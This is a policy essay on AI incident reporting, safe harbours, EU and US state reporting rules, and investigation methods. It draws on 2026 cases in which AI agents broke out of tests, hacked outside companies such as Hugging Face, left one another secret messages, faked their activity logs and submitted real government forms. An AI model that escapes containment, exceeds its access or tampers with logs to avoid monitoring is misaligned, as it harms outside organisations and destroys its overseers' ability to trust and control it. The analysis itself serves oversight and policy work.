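*Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), issued by the Alabama Attorney General's Office, orders OpenAI to identify everyone at the company who has complained or expressed worry about the safety or security of its model tests, and to give their contact details. This request, the eighth, has no date limit and is not confined to the Hugging Face test, as The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out. The ninth request covers documents about those concerns, and others cover any further cases in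 which a model used login details it had found or entered a system without permission.

The state has sensible reasons to ask, since staff warnings could show that OpenAI knew about the danger, and the people who gave them may be the best witnesses. In June, the Florida Attorney General's Office had announced a lawsuit accusing the company of suppressing internal safety warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026), and a court can hardly judge that accusation without seeing the warnings. The 15 attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI not retaliate against whistleblowers.

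But an engineer with a vague worry about a test may hesitate to put it in writing, because her name could end up on a list that her employer compiles and state lawyers read. She may mention it over lunch instead, and then nobody can look it up when the same thing happens to another team. Wei and Heim note that companies, too, sometimes keep less documentation because they fear that opponents will use it in court. Nobody has yet shown that the subpoena has had either effect at OpenAI, but it creates a clear incentive to write less down.

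Katherine Robertson, the state lawyer who signed the subpoena, said in September that Alabama was hoping to hear "here's what we did wrong, here's what didn't work" from the company (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*). The state had not received everything it sought, and it would use the answers to decide whether to take further legal action. Even an honest company in that position can have its lawyers review every sentence first, which is likely to make its account slower to arrive and less informative.

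Even if Alabama had made such a promise, it would have protected OpenAI only from action by Alabama. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported a separate multi-state investigation in June, and the EU is also investigating the company. For broader protection in the United States, Congress would probably have to pass a law that binds state authorities and courts, as it did for hospitals, but that law would not bind the EU.

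### What a safe harbour could promise

AI developers have no equivalent of ASRS, and SAFE, a scheme for sharing lessons between them, has no safe harbour. This could deter companies from reporting incidents. In a hypothetical example, a company finds that its agent entered a supplier's server but did no damage. It expects $10 million in penalties if the authorities learn of this, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance they will find out even if it stays silent. Its expected penalties are therefore $2 million if it stays silent and $10 million if it reports.

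Lawmakers could respond by punishing silence. If *L* is the penalty for the event and *q* the chance of discovery, they would need an extra penalty for concealment of at least

*L* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

to make reporting the cheaper choice. Here that is $40 million. The rarer discovery is, the larger the extra penalty has to be, and near misses are hard to discover because they leave no victim to complain.

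A safe harbour lowers the expected cost of reporting. If the authorities can't use the report, or anything they learned only because of it, a company that reports faces the same expected cost as one that stays silent, $2 million. If they also halve the penalty for a company that reported, its expected cost drops to $1 million, and reporting becomes the better choice even for a company that cares only about money.

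The calculation depends on a strict rule about how reports may be used. A state lawyer who has read a report knows where to look for evidence, and it may be impossible to prove later that she would not have found that evidence without the report. The simplest solution, which aviation chose, is for the body that reads the reports not to pass them to the authorities. The original logs should remain available to investigators who learn of the event independently, just as medical records remain available to patients' lawyers. Otherwise a company could keep its most damaging documents from investigators by attaching them to a report.

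FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009) describes another FAA programme, which lets airlines and manufacturers disclose apparent violations of certain rules. Companies disclose directly to the regulator, which is a drawback of using this programme instead of ASRS as a model for AI. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* warns that the FAA can refuse leniency if it thinks the violation raises doubts about whether the company is qualified to operate, so a company could disclose a serious problem and receive no protection.

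An AI reporting scheme needs short deadlines because other developers may have the same weakness. A company could send a brief notice within 72 hours, as in Denmark, and the details a few weeks later. Deciding when the deadline should run from is harder. If it runs from when senior managers hear of the event, they have a reason to avoid hearing of it. If it runs from when the company should have known, a company that searches its old files may find that it has already missed the deadline. Anthropic found its January incident only in August, when staff were gathering files for METR. The deadline should therefore normally run from when any employee recognises the event, and a company that finds an old event through its own search should get a new deadline.

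**Exclusions.** A safe harbour should not protect gross negligence, such as switching off a monitor to meet a launch date after staff have warned that an agent is escaping containment. Someone independent should decide whether a case qualifies for protection, because companies won't trust the promise if the regulator can withdraw it after reading the report. The exclusion for crimes also needs careful wording. A person who breaks into a server usually commits a crime, but an agent may break into one without anyone at its company intending it. If any possible computer crime cancelled the protection, companies might not report the control incidents that are most important to learn about.

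If an agent gets into another organisation's systems, the developer, whether or not it uses the safe harbour, should have to tell that organisation quickly. ASRS provides little guidance on this because it excludes accidents. The first two organisations that Anthropic contacted had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not have protected themselves without being told. Applying the duty to every developer also means that a company doesn't take on an extra burden by reporting under the safe harbour.

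The protection should also depend on corrective action. A company that reports the same fault three times without fixing it is using the scheme to shield itself from penalties. The FAA deals with repeat offenders crudely, by withholding its waiver from any pilot with a violation in the past five years. For AI companies, it would be better to check whether they made the repairs they promised, since a company that runs millions of tests will have more events to report than one pilot does.

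### The case against protection

A strong argument against safe harbours is that they can make it harder for people who have been harmed to get redress. If an AI agent copies someone's private data, she needs to know what happened and may need documents to prove it. A scheme that keeps those documents from her protects the company to her detriment. Wei and Heim describe how manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public, and an AI company could use a reporting scheme in the same way.

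Accountability can also prevent harm. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023) on US laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced identity theft complaints by about 10 per cent on average, possibly because they deterred careless practices. If a safe harbour left companies with little penalty for any failure, they might take more risks and just report the results.

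Pilots are also less likely than companies to abuse a safe harbour. A pilot who flies carelessly may die in a crash, so she has a strong reason to be careful even when the FAA will not punish her. An AI company may profit from rushing a test while other people suffer the harm. This is probably the best reason not to give companies all the protections that ASRS gives pilots.

Supporters reply that for most near misses there is nothing for a court to compensate. Without protection, they argue, the authorities never hear about these events, so they can't penalize anyone for them. This argument is convincing for hazards, near misses and control incidents that did no harm. It gets weaker as the harm grows, because serious harm is more likely to come to light anyway and its victims have a claim to the evidence.

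Lawmakers can therefore give strong protection to reports made before harm occurs and only slight protection to those made afterwards. Under such a rule, regulators and plaintiffs could not have used a report about the message board that OpenAI staff saw in May 2026 against OpenAI. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI could have earned a smaller penalty by reporting quickly, but it would still have had to tell Hugging Face, keep its records for investigators and pay for any damage. This would give companies a reason to report early signs while strong protection is still available.

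A safe harbour law could still go wrong. Companies will argue that harmful events were near misses, and some harms, such as criminals using stolen data a year later, appear only after a report has gained protection. The best evidence that safe harbours work comes from individual pilots and controllers, not from large companies with lawyers. Congress could reasonably limit such a law to five years, then check whether companies had reported hazards that nobody else knew about and had fixed them.

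### Why voluntary reports can't give a rate

Even a very successful voluntary scheme can't show how often something happens. As with Edmondson's hospital units, a lower count may mean fewer events or less reporting. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a voluntary programme for charter operators, and its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) recorded a fall from 210 reports in January to 146 in June. The review gave better weather, safer operators and less reporting as possible explanations. A safety manager can't tell from the count alone whether safety improved.

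Report counts are also hard to compare between groups. In February 2026, NASA received 266 reports from air traffic controllers and 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots. This doesn't mean controllers make fewer mistakes, because there are fewer controllers and they have a reporting programme of their own. Pilots who think they have broken a rule also have an extra reason to report to NASA, because a prompt report can save them from a penalty. The reports therefore probably include too many of those events and too few for which nobody could be blamed.

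Estimating a reporting rate requires another source of information about the same events. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems, but few kinds of event leave such obvious evidence.

AI companies are in a better position, because they can keep records of nearly everything their agents do. Suppose staff report 40 unauthorised logins in a month, and a search of the logs finds 50, including 20 that staff had reported. Staff therefore reported 40 per cent of the logins that the search found. If they also reported 40 per cent of those it missed, there were about 100 in total. This estimate assumes that the search and the staff find events independently. If both tend to notice the obvious ones and miss the subtle ones, the true total is higher. The search also finds only the kinds of event that somebody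 thought to look for, and staff reports are one of the best ways to learn what else to search for.

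## Government reporting rules and the events they miss

Voluntary schemes receive only what people choose to send, but governments can order companies to report. The European Union and three US states now have laws that do this for AI. Most of these laws apply only after serious harm, and the agent incidents of 2026 caused little of it. An AI company whose agent breaks into another company's servers may therefore have no clear duty to tell any government.

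### Who has to report what

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Malfunctions that lead to death or other serious harm | National authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the largest general-purpose models | "Serious incidents" | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
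| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents" | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | The same | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Illinois' SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Frontier developers | Essentially the same | The state | 72 hours |

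Article 73 of the AI Act covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), a malfunction counts if it leads "directly or indirectly" to harm to people's health, to critical infrastructure, to fundamental rights, or to property or the environment. Hunton, another law firm, gave August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 has little practical effect until those rules apply.

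Article 55 matters more for a frontier model that misbehaves in its developer's own tests, because such a model is not usually a high-risk system. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the article's duty to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins.

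The state laws apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only California's is in force so far. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, lists the reporting deadlines as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. The deadlines also start at different moments. California's starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer either concludes that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe so. A New York company therefore can't gain much time by delaying its decision about whether an incident happened.

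The reports can be very short. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a report to give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. New York requires the same information. A company could comply without explaining how the agent got out, how long it took anyone to notice, or whether staff had seen something similar before.

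California also requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could reveal trouble that never becomes a reportable incident. But the requirement applies only if the company has made an assessment. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that if a law sets no minimum standard for risk assessments, a company can reduce what it has to report by assessing less.

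### The Hugging Face breach under each definition

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. The table compares that event with each part of the two main definitions.

| Part of the definition | Did the breach meet it? |
|---|---|
| **State laws** | |
| Someone gets at a frontier model's weights, and death or injury results | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
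| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |
| **EU AI Act** | |
| Death or serious harm to health | No |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Apparently not |
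| Breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | Apparently not |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Doubtful |
| A cybersecurity breach, which Commission guidance adds | Yes, but the guidance isn't binding |

Under the state laws, whether the incident had to be reported depends on the fourth part, which has three conditions. Arnold and Llerena assessed them in July, when few details were public. On the first condition, they thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI or might simply have used every available means to solve the task. The second was arguably met, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They thought the third was the hardest to satisfy, because an intrusion with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties.

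Evidence that came out later makes deception easier to show. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks very much like an attempt to defeat monitoring. On the third condition, one could argue that agents able to find unknown software flaws and use them against a stranger, without instructions, make a catastrophic cyberattack more likely, but a reasonable official could decide either way.

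California decided that the breach didn't qualify. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR and Redwood published their findings more than two weeks later, so California decided before some of the most relevant evidence was public. Arnold and Llerena had already identified the underlying flaw, which is that the fourth part requires a company to report only if it can tell that its model was deceptive and that the risk has grown. People often can't determine either of these things until somebody has reported and investigated the event.

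A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That principle is fair, because most break-ins at AI companies are ordinary crimes. But in this case AI agents attacked an outside company against their developer's wishes, and a law about frontier AI that doesn't clearly cover such an attack sets the threshold in the wrong place. A California State Assembly bill analysis describes the reporting system as a way to track "severe or high-risk events", and an unplanned AI attack on another company's servers seems high-risk in the ordinary sense.

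State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but since the breach they have called for strengthening SB 53.

### What happened when OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office about the breach. The Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about their incidents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The requests cover security, outside evaluation, and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

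The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December 2026, although some accounts call its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic an investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open in December or January.

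Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, say the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover it, because the harm fits none of the definition's categories. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this breach was reportable but future ones may not be.

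Whether the Act applies to testing is also disputed. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though MLex (2026) notes that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent that escapes during development has been put into service.

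The official's reading is a sensible way to protect outsiders, but it would do little for learning. Under it, the Commission could act on the July break-in at Hugging Face but not on the message board that OpenAI staff saw in May, because the message board was still inside the company. Yet responding to the message board could have prevented the break-in.

### The next company's decision

If another developer finds that its agent briefly entered a stranger's server, its lawyers will look at what happened to OpenAI. OpenAI had no duty to report in California. It did report in Europe, where the AI Office asked for more information and may now open a case that could lead to a fine of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales.

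This may have affected OpenAI's next decision. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a later security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). We don't know why OpenAI didn't file one. Its lawyers may simply have thought the incident wasn't serious enough to count.

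The AI Office would have heard about OpenAI's incident even without a report, because Hugging Face had announced the breach before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's trouble therefore can't be blamed on reporting. Anthropic, which found its incidents by searching its own files, got the same kind of request. The better lesson for a company is that a report with little detail earns very little goodwill. But a company with an incident that nobody else has noticed could still reasonably expect less trouble from staying silent than from reporting.

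The Commission's reporting template says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. This offers some reassurance, but the template does not promise to keep the report out of a case against the company, as a safe harbour would. If the Commission opens proceedings, it could help the next company decide whether to report by explaining publicly how much credit OpenAI got for reporting and what a sufficient first report would have contained.

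### Late disclosures and what deadlines can fix

People affected by several other events in 2026 learned of them only after long delays. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

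Anthropic's cases had a different cause. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

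A reporting deadline would have helped in Australia, because OpenAI knew about the breach and waited. It would have made little difference in Philadelphia, where nearly all the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew. Shortening a deadline from 15 days to 72 hours can save 12 days at most, while better monitoring could have saved about two months. A law that sets only a deadline can make companies slower to look for incidents, since the reporting period doesn't start until they find one.

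Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in the state laws. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first yearly summary of critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, according to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary could be nearly empty, even though it covers AI's most eventful year yet, unless companies have reported events the public hasn't heard about.

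### Washington's voluntary practices

Fischer and Presta also found that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report a breakout. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA contains ten practices, but they are voluntary. The guidance defines a control incident more broadly than any of the laws above.

The agencies want companies to prepare by deciding how they will score the severity of incidents and near misses, running drills, and setting up a channel for outsiders to report that an agent has reached them. Such a channel could save time in a case like Hugging Face's, where the victim discovered the attack before the developer did.

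After an event, the company should collect and keep the evidence, verify and strengthen its containment before agents resume work, and then coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer adds that the guidance calls for logs that reveal any tampering, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report. The guidance also provides channels for reporting near misses to the three agencies. A report along these lines would be far more useful to other developers than the short statement that satisfies California's rules.

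A company with something embarrassing to hide can ignore the guidance without legal penalty. California's law may offer a remedy. Under the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules if its standards are at least as strict. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document, and failing to do so becomes a violation of state law. This provision could make voluntary federal standards enforceable without an act of Congress, although the October guidance might not qualify as it stands and no company would have to choose it.

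The White House is planning something more demanding. According to Hoefer, its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that developers must report incidents with their models immediately and act fast to repair any damage. At its first formal meeting, the task force assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to work out how companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the federal government. The reporting requirement doesn't yet have an obvious basis in law. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may comply anyway, but they will need to know what "immediately" means and whether they must report near misses.

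Who receives the reports also matters. A defence official can act quickly on a national security threat, but is a less natural choice to receive a report that a test environment was badly set up, particularly if other parts of the government are investigating the company. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the sharing of incident information, and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users, as areas for future work, so the agencies have not settled these questions.

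### Driverless cars and the Cruise case

Driverless cars are another young technology, but US companies have had to report their crashes since 2021. That June, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, issued a standing general order to car makers and driverless-car operators. The order requires them to report certain crashes if the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. At first they had one day to report the most serious crashes, but a 2025 amendment extended this to five.

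The order requires a company to report a crash if it knows that the system was on and that the car hit something. The company doesn't need to decide whether its software caused the crash, or whether the crash shows that driverless cars are more dangerous than people thought. The fourth part of the state AI definition would be much easier to apply if it worked like this. For example, it could require a report whenever an agent enters a system outside its permitted limits, and leave the questions about deception and catastrophe to the investigation.

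But a clear duty to report doesn't guarantee an honest report. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran into her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging, although people at the company knew about it.

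The dragging was the most important fact in the case. Almost any car might have hit someone thrown in front of it, but a careful human driver would probably not have moved off with the woman underneath. Once the fault was known, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a similar collision.

Cruise's fines were small compared with the billions General Motors had spent on the business. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA, $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. The total was about $2.1 million. Losing its permits did far more damage. California's motor vehicle department suspended them three weeks after the crash, partly on the grounds that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise halted its driverless service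 across the country, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis.

AI developers don't need a permit to train or test a model, so a regulator that catches a developer filing a misleading report can't threaten to take one away. SB 53 limits civil penalties to $1 million per violation. A fine that size would matter little to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, although the company might well fear the publicity.

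Compulsory crash reports help NHTSA spot a fault that recurs in one company's cars and open an investigation, but NHTSA can't calculate a crash rate from them because the order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drove. Several companies may also report the same crash, and cars that send their makers detailed data will have more of their minor crashes reported. An AI rule could let regulators calculate incident rates by requiring developers to report the number and type of agent runs alongside their incidents.

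California went further and tried something close to compulsory near-miss reporting. For years it required companies testing self-driving cars to report every "disengagement", meaning each time a human took over because the system had failed or safety required it. Companies interpreted this differently, and any of them could improve its figures by testing on easier roads. Several complained that the public was using the numbers to rank them. The reports contained some information about each company's testing, but it was a mistake to use them to compare companies. Any published count of AI near misses would tempt people to make the same mistake.

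### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the research organisation in September 2026, uses the Hugging Face case to argue for changes to both the state and EU rules. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend compulsory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
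3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and make sure the whole industry hears the lessons.

The second recommendation is probably the most urgent, because companies often run their most capable models internally before anyone else can use them, sometimes with safeguards switched off, as OpenAI did in this test. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow, so a law that applies only from release will miss more and more of what matters.

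The fourth addresses the problem of finding out who was operating the system that caused an incident, which older industries rarely have. When a plane crashes, everyone can find out who was operating it. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but the public didn't learn whose agent it was until OpenAI came forward five days later. If OpenAI had not linked its agent to the attack, Hugging Face might never have known whom to ask for an explanation.

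Preserving data makes the other duties enforceable, because an inspector needs a company's logs to check whether it reported its near misses. The details will be contentious because AI agents produce enormous amounts of text, some of it containing customers' private information. A rule could require companies to keep full records of high-risk tests for a year or two, but only a sample of the rest.

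Neither the EU nor the states now require an independent investigation. OpenAI voluntarily let METR and Redwood investigate, and Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had responded. Investigators in a compulsory investigation would not have to accept such limits.

### Should near-miss reports be compulsory?

The main argument for mandatory reporting is that the companies with the most to teach others may be the least willing to report voluntarily. If everyone has to report, a careful company loses less by being honest. The Commission's expert advisers are concerned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report.

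The first of three serious costs is a flood of trivial reports. Anthropic's scan of its own transcripts raised over two million flags for each serious incident it found, so a law that required a report for every suspicious sign would overwhelm the people who read the reports. A company worried about penalties would also tend to report anything doubtful, since nobody gets fined for reporting too much.

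The second is defensive drafting. Hoefer points out that the candid details that help other developers could help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much. The more events a company has to report, the more often its lawyers will edit the account first. California and New York exempt incident reports from public records laws. The exemption keeps the reports from competitors and journalists, but it doesn't stop the state from using them against the company.

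Third, regulators may not have enough people who can understand the reports. In California, reports go to an emergency management office, and in New York they go to a financial regulator. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws also restrict how agencies can share what they learn about companies' internal use of AI.

The design of the rule can greatly affect how many staff the regulator needs, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that each of five developers has 200 blocked attempts a month, in which an agent tries to break a limit and a control stops it, and two successful breaches. If the regulator requires a separate report on each blocked attempt and spends two hours on each report, the 12,000 reports a year will take 24,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 12 people. The 120 breaches, at 40 hours each, will take another two to three people. If the developers instead summarise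 their blocked attempts every quarter, the regulator will receive 20 summaries a year, and about three people could handle both the summaries and the breaches.

This suggests requiring an individual report whenever an agent breaks a significant limit, even if no one is harmed, but only regular totals and short descriptions for attempts that a control stopped. Staff could still report a worrying blocked attempt to a confidential scheme, where an analyst could follow it up. Arnold and Llerena similarly favour periodic reports for most events, and a brief notice first when a full report would interfere with containing the problem. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, which should reduce the need for lawyers to soften each one.

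A requirement to report totals may tempt companies not to look for blocked attempts, because a company that installs better monitors will find more of them and look worse. Regulators could reduce this temptation by setting a minimum standard of monitoring, requiring each company to describe what it searched, and never treating a rise in the count as a violation. They should also keep the power to change the categories by regulation, since an attempt that looks alarming in 2026 may be routine and well understood a year later.

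## Finding out why it happened

An incident report records what went wrong, but preventing a repeat also requires finding out why, and the answer depends a good deal on who investigates. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. They charged the person behind the wheel, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, also concluded that the operator had been looking at her phone, but it went on to examine why so much had depended on her. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Its managers rarely checked whether operators were watching the road, and its engineers had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever their own software was driving. The board traced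 several of these failures to an "inadequate safety culture".

The guilty plea settled who would be held responsible for the death, but the board's findings were more useful to other companies, which could check how many people sat in their own test cars.

### Keeping safety and blame apart

Aviation made this separation a rule. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which the UN's aviation agency ICAO maintains, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not "to apportion blame or liability". Countries can still prosecute people, but ICAO wants them to do so in proceedings separate from the investigation. Countries should also keep cockpit recordings and witness statements out of those proceedings, unless a competent authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations.

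The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, because a board that investigates crashes may have to criticise the department and the aviation regulator inside it. It can subpoena evidence but can't write rules or fine anyone. It makes recommendations, and the transportation secretary has 90 days to reply to those addressed to the department.

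US law also bars anyone from using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. Courts do admit its investigators' factual reports, so a bereaved family can use the measurements of the wreckage but not the board's opinion about the cause. The board lets manufacturers and airlines help gather facts, since they know the aircraft best, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers and keeps the companies out of its deliberations about the cause.

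Even this independence has limits. In May 2025 the White House removed the board's vice-chairman before his term ended. Still, the arrangement gives an engineer a reason to be frank with investigators, and victims lose little because the underlying facts stay available to them. US law gives investigations of AI incidents no comparable protection.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Cybersecurity, another fairly young field, tried to copy the NTSB. In May 2021, after Russian hackers broke into US agencies through software made by SolarWinds, President Joe Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set up a Cyber Safety Review Board. Its members were officials and industry experts who served part-time. In 2022 they published a report on a flaw in Log4j, free software used in a vast number of products. In 2023 they published another on Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them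 teenagers, who had broken into large companies with fairly simple methods.

The third report, in 2024, was the most important. Chinese hackers had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. The board judged the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It found that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key, and that the company had left a mistaken public explanation uncorrected for months while the board kept asking about it. Microsoft accepted responsibility. Although the board had no power to punish anyone, it got Microsoft to correct the explanation and later to tie part of its top executives' pay to security.

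The board was fragile, though. It couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, and members who worked for a competitor of the company under review had to step aside. It never examined the SolarWinds attack, although Biden had ordered it to start there. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US telephone companies. Biden had created the board by executive order, so ending it didn't take an act of Congress. A similar body for AI should be established by statute, with full-time investigators and the power to demand records.

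### From evidence to corrective actions

Investigators begin by preserving evidence. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends doing this "before allowing a preferred explanation to harden" into the official account. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI at first reported that its agents had broken in to steal the solutions to a test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's investigators later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. A company that had already accepted the first explanation would have concentrated on hiding the answers better.

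The next step is to build a timeline of what happened and what each person knew at each point. This can be difficult when the incident involves AI agents. The transcripts METR received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the action times and check their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

Once they have a timeline, investigators can separate the trigger, which set the event off, from the conditions that allowed it to do damage. Irregular, which builds security tests for AI developers, describes an example in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It had invented a company name for a test, and the name turned out to match a real web domain. The match was the trigger, and the condition was the model's access to the open internet, without which it could not have reached the domain. Checking names more carefully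 would prevent that accident, but removing internet access would prevent many others as well. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an open connection was also a condition in all four of the company's incidents.

Investigators test a suspected cause by asking whether the outcome would have been different without it. This test fails when two causes could each have produced the outcome alone, because removing either one changes nothing, which wrongly suggests that neither mattered. In the OpenAI case, for example, deleting the agents' main message board would probably not have stopped them cooperating, because they had used at least one other board before it and also exchanged files through outside services. Investigators need to test such causes together, in this case by asking what would have happened if the agents had had no way to communicate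 at all.

AI investigators can sometimes test a suspected cause by removing it and rerunning the event. Suppose an agent given an impossible task tries to leave its environment in 30 of 100 runs, but in only three of 100 when the task is solvable. The impossible task was clearly an important cause. If the agent had still tried in 24 runs, chance could easily explain the difference. Air crash investigators don't have this advantage, and AI investigators have it only if the company has kept the exact model and settings. The results can mislead if the agent behaves better because it suspects a test, and an event involving hundreds of interacting agents will rarely happen the same way twice.

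The investigation ends with a list of corrective actions. The strongest are usually those that don't depend on anyone's memory. Removing the internet connection from a test machine is better than adding an alarm to it, and both are better than emailing engineers a reminder to be careful.

### One root cause or several

Many companies look for a single root cause. The best-known method is the Five Whys, which Toyota made famous. The investigator asks why something happened, then why that happened, and so on, about five times. Take again the agent that found a password and logged in to a company server. It logged in because the password was there. The password was there because an engineer had left it, and she had left it because she was hurrying. Many investigators would stop at this point and recommend reminding engineers to remove passwords.

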